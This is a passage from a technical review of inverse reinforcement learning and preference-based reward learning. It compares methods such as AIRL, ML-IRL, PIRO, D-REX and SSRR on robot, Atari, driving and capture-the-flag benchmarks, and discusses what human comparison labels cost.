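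Retraining can fail even when the learned reward is good. In the same study, policies trained with PPO on the PPO-learned rewards did well in the simplest maze transfer, but did worse than policies trained with SAC on the same rewards in the harder transfers. SAC explores more, which probably helped it find high-reward behaviour. Before concluding that the reward is bad, it is therefore worth trying a second algorithm and checking that the first can learn the task from the true reward, if it is available.

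## Whether high dimension, the adversarial game or poor demonstrations cause the failures

Papers on preference-based IRL often report that adversarial methods do not scale to high-dimensional tasks. One possible cause is that large state spaces make it too hard to learn a reward from demonstrations at all, which would be a strong reason to collect comparisons instead. The failures could also come from training the policy against a discriminator, which other ways of learning from demonstrations avoid, or from scarce or bad demonstrations. Experiments that change only the method and keep the task and demonstrations fixed can help distinguish these explanations.

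### Evidence from video games

Tucker and colleagues were the first to apply adversarial IRL to video games. They added convolutional networks, which suit images, to AIRL and trained the policy with PPO. They used only eight demonstrations, but these were good because they came from a policy trained on the true reward.

This baseline never did better than random play on Atari, and it scored zero on the racing game Enduro. It scored some points on Catcher, a much simpler game where a paddle catches falling blocks.

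Giving the discriminator more data was the most useful change. The original AIRL trains it on the policy's most recent run, which was only 1,024 steps long here, so Tucker and colleagues added earlier runs. AIRL then came close to the expert's score on Catcher, although its results varied widely. On Enduro the car learned to accelerate and stay on the road, but not to avoid other vehicles. It scored some points, while the expert scored over 400.

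Another of their experiments bears more directly on dimension. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each frame into a short code from which it can reconstruct the frame, and gave the discriminator the codes instead of the raw images. If the size of the input were the main obstacle to learning the reward, this should have helped a lot. On Catcher it made no difference to the score. On Enduro it greatly reduced overfitting, and a discriminator trained on 1,024 encoded frames misclassified fewer new expert frames than one trained on 16 times as many raw frames. But the amount of data affected the policy's score more than the encoding did. The test doesn't fully isolate the effect of dimension, because the policy still saw raw pixels, but it suggests that dimension was not the only problem.

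Tucker and colleagues concluded that adversarial methods can learn rewards in video games "provided the variance can be managed". They blamed unstable training and thought better techniques could fix it.

Later papers have drawn a broader conclusion from results on Atari. *SPLASH!*, published in 2025, states that adversarial methods "tend to perform poorly on complex high-dimensional tasks such as Atari". A few paragraphs later, it criticises another method for starting with an adversarial step, which it says "tends to perform poorly on high-dimensional problems". It cites the same three references for both statements, but the second omits Atari. One of the references is the T-REX paper, which used GAIL, and Tucker and colleagues used only video games. Neither tested AIRL on a robot with good demonstrations.

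### AIRL and other methods on the same robots

Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) ran such a test in *f-IRL*, using 1, 4 or 16 expert trajectories on four simulated robots, including Walker2d, which walks on two legs in a flat plane. They compared four methods: AIRL; maximum-entropy IRL, which updates the reward directly from the difference between the expert's trajectories and the policy's; f-MAX, a variant of AIRL that learns only a policy; and their own f-IRL, which adjusts the reward so that the policy visits states about as often as the expert does. All the learned rewards depended only on the state.

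The scores below are fractions of the expert's return with one demonstration, averaged over three runs:

| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | Half-Cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| f-MAX | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| f-IRL | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.82 |

AIRL scored the same with 16 trajectories as with one, so a shortage of demonstrations does not explain its failures. The other methods learned from the same demonstrations on the same robots, which rules out poor demonstrations and makes dimension an unlikely cause. Adversarial training alone was not enough to cause failure either, because f-MAX is adversarial and reached at least about half the expert's score on every robot.

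f-IRL also trains a discriminator, to estimate how much more often the expert visits a state than the policy does. But it keeps the reward in a separate network and changes that network gradually, so the final reward does not depend on the discriminator's last contest with the policy. Ni and colleagues checked this by freezing the rewards and training new policies on them from scratch. The new policies reached 82% to 102% of the expert's return with f-IRL's rewards, and 79% to 96% with those from maximum-entropy IRL. The only AIRL reward good enough to be worth testing, for Half-Cheetah, gave −3%.

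The reason AIRL did so badly is less clear. In the 2017 experiments, its state-only version reached 71% of the expert's score on Ant. That version trained its policy with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a predecessor of PPO, whereas Ni and colleagues rebuilt AIRL around SAC and reported poor results "even after tremendous tuning". AIRL's conflict with SAC, described in the previous section, may therefore account for much of the failure.

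Several later reports of AIRL failing share this setup. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* used SAC for every method, with expert data from the f-IRL project. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) also used SAC and omitted AIRL from its results because of "consistent poor performance" despite extensive tuning. These reports may partly repeat the same unfavourable choice of algorithm rather than independently confirm that AIRL fails.

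### Dimension and noisy demonstrations

If dimension were the main problem, AIRL should get steadily worse as the state grows. Xu, Gao and Hsu (2022), in *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested it on six tasks of increasing size. They took the code for AIRL, GAIL and f-IRL from the f-IRL project and searched for good settings for every method on every task. The scores are again fractions of the expert's return, and RHIRL is their own method:

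| Task | State | AIRL | GAIL | f-IRL | RHIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3 numbers | 1.05 | 0.88 | 1.07 | 1.06 |
| LunarLander | 8 numbers | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 1.05 |
| Hopper | 11 numbers | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Walker2d | 17 numbers | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Ant | 111 numbers | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| CarRacing | 96 × 96 image | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.40 |

AIRL scored 0.74 on a task whose state has 8 numbers, 0.01 on Hopper, which has 11, and slightly more than that on a task with 111. Three extra numbers are unlikely to have caused the drop on Hopper, so something else about the task probably mattered. Xu and colleagues gave every task a fixed length, so an incentive to end episodes early can't explain the drop either.

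Every method did much worse on CarRacing, which uses image inputs, including f-IRL, which had matched or nearly matched the expert on Hopper and Walker2d. Learning a reward from pixels therefore seems to be hard for demonstration-based methods in general, and the Atari results are poor evidence of weaknesses specific to AIRL.

Receding-horizon IRL (RHIRL) makes the problem smaller by planning only a few steps ahead. From the current state, it tries many short sequences of actions in a simulator and gives more weight to those with higher learned reward. It compares the resulting states with the expert's over the same stretch, updates the reward, takes one step and repeats. On Hopper, planning 5 steps ahead gave a final score of only 1,100. Planning 20 steps ahead gave 3,072 within a million simulator steps, while planning 100 steps ahead gave 3,083 but took more than ten million. The method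 needs a simulator that can restart from any state the robot reaches, so it can't learn directly on a physical robot.

Xu and colleagues also tested imperfect demonstrations by adding random noise to the expert's controls. With the most noise, GAIL's score on Hopper fell from 0.82 of the expert's to 0.24, and f-IRL's fell from 0.96 to 0.43. RHIRL, which models the noise explicitly, stayed at about 0.96. Noisy demonstrations can therefore greatly lower the score of an adversarial method like GAIL or a non-adversarial one like f-IRL, but AIRL failed even with clean demonstrations.

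Despite this noise, the expert still intended the correct actions. T-REX's demonstrators, however, performed badly in a consistent way, so modelling random control errors would not reveal what they should have done instead.

### Likelihood-based inverse reinforcement learning

Maximum-likelihood IRL (ML-IRL), which *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* introduced, learns from demonstrations without a classifier. It looks for the reward that makes the expert's recorded actions most probable:

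L(θ) = E[Σ γᵗ log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ)]

The average is over the expert's trajectories, and π_θ is the policy that maximises return plus entropy under the reward r_θ. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, this has the same solution as maximum-entropy IRL. The gradient also has the same form, which is the discounted sum of ∇r_θ along the expert's trajectories minus the same sum along the policy's.

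Done exactly, this would require training a new optimal policy after every change to the reward. ML-IRL instead alternates one round of policy improvement with one reward update, using steps small enough to keep the policy close to optimal for the current reward. The paper proves that the policy's remaining error and the gradient both shrink towards zero. When the reward is a neural network, this guarantees only that learning approaches a stationary point, which may not be the best available reward.

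Suppose an expert chooses between two buttons and presses the first button 88% of the time. Let x be the first button's reward minus the second's, starting at zero. The policy then presses each button half the time, and the gradient is 0.88 − 0.50 = 0.38, so x rises. As x rises, the policy presses the first button more often. At x = 2, the policy also presses it 88% of the time, so the gradient is zero and the reward stops changing.

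The policy has to keep up. If it stayed at 50%, the expert's average reward would exceed the policy's by 0.38x, and a learner trying to maximise this gap would raise x without limit.

Like adversarial training, ML-IRL raises the reward for the expert's behavior and lowers it for the policy's, even though it is labeled "non-adversarial". But it has no classifier that could overfit or separate the two too easily, and no log π term inside a discriminator. Its reward is an ordinary function that a user can freeze and reuse.

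The method did well in its original experiments. With one trajectory on Humanoid, it scored 5,390 with a state-only reward and 5,241 with a state-action reward. The expert scored 5,351, GAIL 3,016 and behavioural cloning 78. In the transfer test with the disabled ant, a new policy trained on the learned reward scored 187.7. That is 59% of the 320.2 that a policy trained on the ground-truth reward achieved, but more than the 130.3 that Fu and colleagues reported for AIRL in 2017.

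### Limiting how far the reward can move

Small steps do not guarantee that every update makes the demonstrations more probable. In *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025) tried to provide that guarantee by limiting how much the reward can change at once. Their theoretical method chooses the reward that maximises the gap between the expert's return and the old policy's, minus a penalty equal to a constant C times the largest change in any single reward. They prove that the probability of the demonstrations then never falls, provided that the number of actions is finite and each policy is exactly optimal for its reward.

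The guarantee that the gap never falls is weaker than it sounds. If no reward changes by more than ε, the gap can grow by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). By its formula, C is always larger than 2/(1 − γ), so the penalty exceeds any possible gain and the best choice is to leave the reward unchanged. For CartPole, a simple task of balancing a pole with two actions, C is about 111,374. An approximate version that used this constant had a final score of 19.1, compared with 313.6 for one with an adjustable penalty.

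The practical algorithm, proximal inverse reward optimisation (PIRO), uses the adjustable penalty. PIRO measures how much each update changed the reward over a sample of steps, with a target of 0.5. It multiplies the penalty by 1.5 if the change exceeds 0.75 and divides it by 1.5 if the change is below 0.33. SAC trains the policy between reward updates. The theorem does not cover this version, so the evidence for PIRO is experimental.

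### The PIRO benchmark

Chen and colleagues compared PIRO with a dozen other methods, using a single expert trajectory of 1,000 steps for each walking or running robot. The table gives average ground-truth returns over five runs for the most relevant methods:

| Method | Humanoid | Ant | Walker2d | Hopper | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 5,501.0 | 5,926.2 | 5,524.5 | 3,632.8 | 12,266.1 |
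| AIRL | 281.4 | 991.4 | 72.8 | 13.5 | 2,251.4 |
| GAIL | 508.4 | 996.9 | 4,158.1 | 3,535.7 | 1,298.8 |
| f-IRL | 470.4 | 980.4 | 243.8 | 361.7 | −0.7 |
| ML-IRL | 5,573.4 | 5,382.5 | 4,794.7 | 3,316.4 | 11,873.2 |
| PIRO | 5,954.9 | 5,967.2 | 5,643.7 | 3,362.0 | 12,587.4 |

The robot earns 5 points for each upright step, so AIRL's score of 281.4 means that it fell after roughly 55 steps, or less than a second. ML-IRL slightly outscored the expert with the same single demonstration. One good demonstration can therefore be enough to control a high-dimensional robot, and AIRL's failure there does not by itself justify collecting comparisons. Someone with good demonstrations could try a likelihood-based method first.

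However, the Humanoid scores do not show how well the robot walked, because standing still for all 1,000 steps would earn about 5,000 points, most of the expert's 5,501. The scores also come from policies trained alongside the reward, so they do not show whether the reward could train a new policy. The best evidence that such rewards can do so comes from the smaller robots that Ni and colleagues tested.

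GAIL did well on Walker2d and Hopper while AIRL almost completely failed, so an adversarial method can handle both robots. On Half-Cheetah, however, AIRL scored higher than GAIL. Half-Cheetah's episodes never end early, but the other two robots' episodes end if the robot falls. This pattern fits the bias described in the previous section, which can push AIRL towards falling and GAIL towards staying up. The bias can be only part of the explanation, though, because AIRL also failed on Hopper and Walker2d when Xu and colleagues fixed the length of every episode.

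Chen and colleagues ran all the baselines themselves, keeping each method's original settings except for the batch size and number of training steps, which they made the same for every method. This is a reasonable way to equalise the budget, but it can hurt a method that needs other settings, and f-IRL's results suggest that it did. f-IRL scored 470 on Humanoid in their runs but 5,244 in the original ML-IRL experiments, also with one trajectory. On Half-Cheetah it scored about zero in their runs but 94% of the expert's return in its own paper. GAIL's results are just as inconsistent. Its Humanoid score was 508 in their runs and 3,016 in the ML-IRL experiments, while its Walker2d score was 4,158 in their runs and 1,113 in the ML-IRL experiments.

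A low score in this table is therefore weak evidence against any method, including AIRL. ML-IRL's high score on Humanoid is more convincing, because two research groups got similar results. However, ML-IRL took 93 to 166 seconds per training iteration, while AIRL took 5 to 8.

The likelihood-based methods also had failures. Chen and colleagues tested an ant that had to find its way through three mazes, again with one demonstration each:

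| Method | Small maze | Medium maze | Large maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 35.6 | 26.9 | 11.5 |
| AIRL | 4.5 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| ML-IRL | 4.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| PIRO | 25.7 | 9.4 | 8.8 |

ML-IRL did slightly worse than AIRL in every maze, although it had come close to the expert on the ordinary ant task. Having to find a route seems to have mattered more than the number of state dimensions. PIRO did much better than either, but reached only about a third of the expert's score in the medium maze. When trained on ten human demonstrations to manipulate a pen with a simulated hand, PIRO scored 254 and AIRL −593.9, compared with 1,062.5 for the expert. Switching to a likelihood-based method can therefore fix some of AIRL's failures, but it can still fall far short of the expert on difficult control problems.

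### Adversarial training on humanoids

Work in computer animation suggests that discriminators can work for humanoid bodies. In adversarial motion priors, a method introduced in 2021, a discriminator learns to distinguish short movements in motion-capture recordings from those of a simulated character. Its output is used as a "style" reward for moving like the recordings. Simulated humanoids have learned natural-looking movement this way, and researchers have since used the method on real legged robots.

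These systems solve an easier problem than AIRL. An engineer usually adds a hand-written task reward, for example for moving in a given direction, so the discriminator does not have to learn the character's goal. The discriminator also scores only how the body moves, and omits AIRL's log π term. Their success shows that adversarial training can provide a useful signal on a high-dimensional body, but not that AIRL could recover the whole reward from the same recordings.

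### Driving at a larger scale

AIRL also has trouble outside robotics and with algorithms other than SAC. *DriveMLP* (Canevaro, Schmidt et al., 2026) compared ways of training the same small driving network on two simulators. On Highway-Env, a simple motorway simulator, AIRL used SAC and did almost as well as the best method, with an average reward of 20.4 against 21.0, but it needed three times as many training steps.

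They then moved to nuPlan, a benchmark built from more than 1,500 hours of human driving in four cities. They trained AIRL's policy with PPO and added two techniques from GAN research to stabilise the discriminator. On the main test, in which other cars react to the vehicle, AIRL scored 58.7, compared with 32.4 for behavioural cloning, 78.1 for a mixture of cloning and reinforcement learning, and 86.5 for the best method. AIRL clearly learned something useful, but it fell much further behind on this larger benchmark.

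The best method also used demonstrations and no comparisons. Its reward measured how closely the car matched the recorded driver's position and speed at each moment, with a penalty for crashing, leaving the road or straying too far from the recording. This avoids the adversarial game, but it can train the car only when there is a recorded drive to follow. Canevaro and colleagues note that the reward would be unsuitable even in training if other cars could react, because the recorded driver's path might no longer be the right one. A reward that applies to new situations still requires a method that infers what the driver was trying to do.

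## Where comparisons come from and what they cost

Preference-based methods need a steady supply of comparisons, which in practice have to come from people or from a rule that stands in for them. T-REX instead took its main rankings from the ground-truth reward, which nobody has in a real application. According to *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026), most preference research in robotics still uses such a reward in place of people because human labels cost too much.

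### Asking people during training

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made human comparisons practical for deep reinforcement learning. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the clip in which better things happened. They could also answer "tie" or "can't tell". Answers took 3 to 5 seconds on average. Each simulated robot needed 700 comparisons and each Atari game 5,500, which took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 Atari labels cost about $36, and the computing cost about $25.

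With 700 comparisons, the policies nearly matched policies trained on the true reward in all eight robot tasks. Depending on the task, human answers were anywhere from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient. Atari was harder. Human labels often did about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels, and in Q*bert the policy trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The best argument for the method is that Hopper learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour. This task has no benchmark reward, and a person would find it very hard to demonstrate by controlling Hopper's joints.

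These results probably understate the effort needed to specify a task. Each result with human labels comes from a single run, and one of the researchers judged two of the robots. The contractors also had written instructions, which for Ant were to prefer a robot that was standing upright and to consider speed only as a tiebreaker. Human answers worked better than simulated ones on Ant, apparently because of this instruction, so writing the instructions was partly reward design.

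Clip length also affects how much human time comparisons take. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more informative per comparison but less informative per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was happening. The researchers therefore chose the shortest clips for which judging time grew roughly in proportion to length. They also allowed for careless answers by assuming that a judge picks at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability of either answer never falls below 5%.

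Recent papers report using fewer human labels, although their tasks are not directly comparable. *CLARIFY* (2025) used 20 to 100 labels per run on 1.5-second segments, all provided by its own authors. For *PAWS* (2026), ten people outside the research team each made 50 comparisons per task, or 500 per task in total, for a simulated arm pressing a button or opening a door. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used only 5 human labels to teach a real arm to lift a banana and 10 to teach it to open a drawer. But its method also used 50 demonstrations per task, half of them successful, and generated labels for another 2,000 to 3,000 pairs. A few human labels may be enough in this case because they only need to separate success from failure.

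Some of these labels depend partly on the ground truth. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared segments on a screen that also showed each segment's true return, as a reference for close calls. A user with a new task would not have these returns.

The number of labels can also be a poor measure of effort. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) measured human effort in minutes when comparing preferences with sparse labels, which are quicker to give. After 20 minutes, every preference method did considerably better than the sparse-label method, but plain preferences had no obvious effect on safety.

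People can compare only the behavior that the policy produces, and *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) warns that poor exploration leaves them with little variety to judge.

### Ranking behaviour by noise

Disturbance-based reward extrapolation (D-REX), the method introduced in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, needs no human judgements. It starts from ordinary, unranked demonstrations and makes worse versions of them:

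1. Train a policy to copy the demonstrator by behavioural cloning.
2. Run that policy repeatedly, replacing each action with a random one with probability ε. Use several values of ε, from almost none to 1.
3. Rank every trajectory with less noise above every trajectory with more.
4. Fit a reward to this ranking with T-REX, then train a new policy on the reward.

If a walking robot covers less ground as its actions get noisier, the ranking is evidence that distance matters. A feature that is equally common at every noise level gets little weight.

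For each robot, the researchers used one demonstration of 1,000 steps and generated five trajectories at each of 20 noise levels. For each Atari game, they used 10 demonstrations and generated 20 trajectories at each of five levels. The results below are from the best of three training runs. The "constant reward" column is for a policy that simply received +1 at every step:

| Task | Best demonstration | Cloned policy | GAIL | Constant reward | D-REX |
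|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,167.9 | 943.8 | 2,700.2 | – | 2,072.0 |
| Half-Cheetah | 187.7 | −115.9 | 85.2 | – | 972.9 |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 1,268.6 | 1,778.0 | 5,583.5 | 7,220.0 |
| Breakout | 59 | 29.8 | 0.3 | 68.9 | 94.7 |
| Enduro | 134 | 83.4 | 62.4 | 0 | 247.9 |
| Pong | 14 | 8.6 | −3.4 | −5.3 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 1,013.8 | 737.5 | 17,073.8 | 22,543.8 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 530.0 | 554.0 | 1 | 801.0 |
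| Space Invaders | 930 | 426.5 | 364.8 | 624 | 1,122.5 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks without any human comparisons. But an agent trained on a constant reward also beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert. Staying alive is a large part of those games, and D-REX's Atari rewards were scaled to be always positive, which also favors survival. Enduro and Seaquest are better evidence that D-REX learned something about the task, because a player can survive in both by doing nothing. The agent with the constant reward scored 0 in Enduro and 1 in Seaquest.

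The Atari version also needed some human knowledge. Without it, the learned reward often included a small bonus for staying alive, and the policy sometimes stayed on the start screen and collected this bonus. The researchers added four recordings of a player doing nothing and ranked them last. Ranking inaction last is sensible for most games, but it would be wrong in a task where the safest action is to wait.

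### Does more noise always mean worse behaviour?

D-REX's ranking is correct only if performance falls as noise rises. In the nine tasks above, the researchers found that average performance fell almost steadily. They also give a theoretical argument for this decline. If the cloned policy chooses the best action 80% of the time, and there are so many possible actions that a random one is almost never the best, the chance of a mistake at each step is 1 − 0.8(1 − ε) at noise level ε. That is 20% without noise, 60% at ε = 0.5 and 100% at ε = 1.

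This argument accounts for the number of mistakes but not their severity. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021), in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, point out that noise does little harm while a robot is idle and much more in the middle of a manoeuvre, so a noisier trajectory can turn out better by luck. They add that random behaviour is not the worst possible. A randomly controlled Half-Cheetah stays roughly where it is, which is better than running backwards, and adding noise to a forward-running policy may never produce an example of backward running. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) repeats the objection that performance may not fall steadily with noise in more complex domains.

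A ranking also discards the size of the differences. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2020) considers three trajectories with increasing noise. If the highest and lowest predicted returns are fixed, the ranking loss is smallest when the middle return is exactly halfway between them. This holds whether the noise levels are 0%, 50% and 100% or 0%, 1% and 100%, although a policy with 1% noise should perform almost as well as one with none. In practice, a single network predicts all the returns using shared features, so the middle return may not be exactly halfway, but the ranking itself contains no information to correct the error.

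### Fitting a noise-performance curve

The 2020 paper's alternative, self-supervised reward regression (SSRR), estimates how much each noise level hurts. It first runs AIRL on the poor demonstrations, which gives an initial policy and an initial reward. It adds noise to the policy, scores the resulting trajectories with the initial reward, and fits an S-shaped curve to the scores:

σ(η) = c / (1 + exp(−k(η − x₀))) + y₀

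Here η is the noise level, c and y₀ set the height of the curve, x₀ sets where performance drops, and k sets how sharply. A new reward network then learns to give each trajectory a total reward equal to σ(η). This smooths out errors in the initial reward's scores for individual trajectories. For policies trained on the true reward in five games and five robot tasks, such curves explained an average of 99.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 81.2% under D-REX's assumption.

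AIRL's reward is most reliable near the final policy, while SSRR needs it to score much worse behaviour. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay therefore also added noise to the policy during AIRL training, so that the discriminator saw a wider range of states. They tested both ways of fitting the reward on trajectories from three sources. Each pair of numbers gives the learned reward's correlation with the true reward, first for D-REX's ranking loss and then for SSRR:

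| Source of noisy trajectories | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.845 / 0.883 | −0.023 / −0.050 | 0.621 / 0.649 |
| AIRL | 0.895 / 0.917 | 0.797 / 0.813 | 0.335 / 0.615 |
| AIRL trained with noise | 0.860 / 0.941 | 0.880 / 0.940 | 0.199 / 0.970 |

With cloned trajectories, SSRR was little better than the ranking loss. On Hopper, both methods failed with cloned trajectories and did well with AIRL's, so the source of the trajectories mattered far more than the curve. The curve made a large difference only on Ant with AIRL's trajectories.

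The complete method also led to better policies. SSRR's policies scored 2,853 on Half-Cheetah, 3,298 on Hopper and 3,944 on Ant, compared with 1,619, 1,574 and 2,185 for D-REX. For both methods, the researchers trained on whichever of five learned rewards correlated best with the true reward, which a real user could not do. They also taught a real robot arm a topspin table-tennis stroke from five mediocre demonstrations. The SSRR policy succeeded in 75% of its strokes, compared with 20% for the AIRL policy, and its successful returns were 32% faster than the demonstrations.

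SSRR's main weakness is its adversarial first step, AIRL, which *SPLASH!* describes as computationally intensive. AIRL clearly worked well enough in these experiments, but it failed on Hopper in several comparisons in the previous section. If AIRL fails, SSRR has neither a reasonable policy to degrade nor a reward from which to estimate the curve.

In their 2021 paper, the same researchers replaced the noise with more systematic handicaps, with mixed results. They trained several AIRL policies and tried to make each one worse than the last by giving it fewer demonstrations, smaller networks or a stronger penalty on its weights. The penalty worked very well on Half-Cheetah, where the final policy scored 8,022. On Ant, all three variants scored about 950, below the average demonstration. A stronger penalty also did not always make AIRL's policy worse, since the policy did well at strengths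 of 1 and 100 but acted randomly at 10.

### Long tasks with several parts

D-REX, like T-REX, usually gives each short segment the rank of its whole trajectory. This works for running, where almost any two seconds show the same activity. It works less well in capture the flag, where a boat has to guard its own flag, cross the field, take the opponent's flag and bring it home. A segment from a good game might show a boat waiting near its own flag, while one from a bad game shows a boat escaping with the opponent's. The first segment gets the higher rank, which trains the reward function to score waiting above escaping with the flag.

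D-REX also keeps T-REX's rule that the better segment never starts earlier than the worse one, which causes another problem in games that a team can lose. Suppose a team loses two games, and the policy had less noise in the first. D-REX can then label the end of the first game, when the team is behind, as better than the start of the second, when the score is still level. The learned reward therefore rises as time passes, even when the team is losing.

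*SPLASH!* makes four changes to how D-REX learns a reward:

- It compares whole games, keeping only one step in 40 to save computation.
- It discards a pair if the supposedly better game had a lower score or a worse result.
- It adds a loss that pushes the reward at the end of a won game above the reward at the start of any game in the pair, and the reward at the end of a lost game below it.
- It penalises abrupt changes in reward between successive sampled states, because the comparisons do not directly constrain the states in between.

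As written, the loss term added by the third change oddly levels off only for won games, once the final reward is well above the initial one. For lost games, it keeps falling as the final reward falls, so only the other terms and a short training run limit how negative that reward becomes.

The researchers tested the method on simulated games between teams of two boats. A person played 50 games as one team and won 47, choosing among high-level manoeuvres such as "attack", "guard" and "retreat" instead of steering directly. A policy cloned from these choices won 99 of 100 games against a hand-written opponent, while a policy cloned from the low-level steering in the same demonstrations won 2.

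To test extrapolation, the researchers trained the rewards only on games where at least half of the decisions were random, and excluded games the team won by more than two captures. On better games, SPLASH's predicted returns followed the true returns much more closely than D-REX's did. Within a single game, SPLASH's reward rose when its team captured a flag and fell when the opponents did, while D-REX's was too noisy to show clear progress. Removing individual changes from SPLASH also made its reward noisier.

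D-REX and SPLASH used the same cloned policy and the same number of training pairs, so the comparison is fair in those respects. But SPLASH also used the score and result of each game, and D-REX did not. Some of SPLASH's advantage may come from this information rather than from better use of the rankings. SPLASH requires a reliable score for whole trajectories, which is easy to get in capture the flag but harder for a goal like driving considerately.

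The researchers also ran three games with real boats on the Charles River in Boston. Their team lost 2–1, won 2–1 and drew 2–2 against the hand-written opponent, despite a current that sometimes pushed its attackers out of bounds. The boats ran the cloned policy, and nobody had trained a policy on the learned reward. The games are therefore evidence for cloning high-level decisions but not for the accuracy of the reward, although *SPLASH!* presents them as evidence that the method can learn accurate rewards for realistic tasks.

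### Comparing imagined trajectories

All these methods need trajectories to compare, including bad ones. A simulator can produce them easily, but on a real robot, adding random actions to a policy could damage the machine or injure someone. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, from September 2026, avoids this problem by using comparisons of hypothetical trajectories.

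Its method, called EARS, starts with a description of the task and what the system can observe. Two large language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, discuss what people might care about and write a short list of measurable features. For a pandemic policy, these might include the number of critical cases and the strictness of the lockdown. The models also guess a plausible range for each feature's total over a whole trajectory. An imagined trajectory is just a set of totals, one per feature, chosen at random within these ranges.

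A judge might compare few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown with more cases under lighter rules. EARS selects pairs that differ in at most two features and on which the remaining candidate reward functions disagree most. The learned reward is a weighted sum of the features, so the same weights can score real steps as well as hypothetical feature totals.

The researchers tested EARS on pandemic rules, insulin dosing and motorway traffic, with two true rewards for each. They measured how well the learned reward ranked 500 real trajectories, on a scale from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (correct order). Given 1,000 noiseless or 2,000 noisy comparisons from a simulated judge, EARS generally did better than a language model asked to write the reward directly. It also needed no more comparisons than methods that learn from real trajectories.

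The simulated judge had an unrealistic advantage. A true reward defined on real steps cannot score an imagined total, so the researchers gave the judge a substitute reward fitted to the correct ranking of the same 500 trajectories they used for evaluation. In a more realistic test, a language model made the comparisons from a written description of the goals. EARS then scored between 0.74 and 0.95 for four of the six rewards, but −0.43 and −0.03 for the other two. Asking for a reward directly from the same description did slightly better on the first of those two and clearly better on the second.

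People have not yet judged these imagined trajectories. Some of the combinations may be physically impossible, and it is unclear whether people can compare them sensibly. At the speed of Christiano and colleagues' contractors, 2,000 answers would take two or three hours, but weighing illness against lockdowns should take longer than choosing between two clips of a robot. The researchers did not train policies on the learned rewards because doing so in these environments would have taken too much computation.

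### When neither trajectory is better

Drago and colleagues distinguish two reasons why judges sometimes refuse to choose: the clips may be too unclear to judge, or each may be better in a different way, as with a fast trip and a safe one. Christiano and colleagues discarded all "can't tell" answers, whatever the reason. The human study in *PAWS* did not allow ties, so judges had to pick a side.

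Drago and colleagues' model allows four answers: the first trajectory is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. It gives each answer a score and makes its probability proportional to the exponential of that score. With two objectives, let δ₁ and δ₂ be the first trajectory's advantage on each. The scores are

- first better: (δ₁ + δ₂)/2
- second better: −(δ₁ + δ₂)/2
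- equally good: α
- incomparable: γ|δ₁ − δ₂|/√2 + β

where α, β and γ describe how readily the judge gives the last two answers. Take α = 1, β = 0 and γ = √2. If the first trip is 2 points better on speed and 2 points worse on safety, the model gives "incomparable" a probability of 92%. If it is 2 points better on both, "first better" becomes the most likely answer, at 66%. A standard Bradley-Terry model that added the two objectives together would treat the conflicting pair as a coin toss, exactly like two identical trips.

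This extra information makes the result harder to use. With one reward per objective, there is usually no single best policy, so someone still has to choose among policies that trade the objectives off differently. The user also has to know the number of objectives before fitting the model.

Another solution is to ask people more specific questions. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) let people name the qualities they wanted to judge, such as speed or hygiene, and compare two trajectories on each. In their example, a robot puts toast on a plate. In one attempt it uses its gripper's fingers instead of the spatula, and in another it uses the spatula but drops the toast. People can easily say which attempt is more hygienic, even though it is hard to say which is better overall.

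For the toast task, people made more than 1,477 such judgements on 295 pairs of trajectories, or about five per pair. Each took roughly half as long as a single overall judgement, because people had to watch the videos only once. By that estimate, labelling a pair this way takes about two and a half times as long as making one overall judgement but yields five labels. On four real-robot tasks, the resulting policies averaged 38 percentage points above the next-best method.

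The advantage was less consistent in simulation. In a task that involved putting two objects into the right containers, the method succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 79% for overall preferences with the same number of comparisons, a difference well within the error margins. The way the policy used the rewards mattered much more. Torne and colleagues trained their policy to take a separate target for each quality. When they instead averaged the same learned rewards into one number and used a different training method, success fell to 18%. Because both changed at once, it is unclear how much of the drop came from averaging the rewards.

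## Whether rewards learned from comparisons survive optimisation

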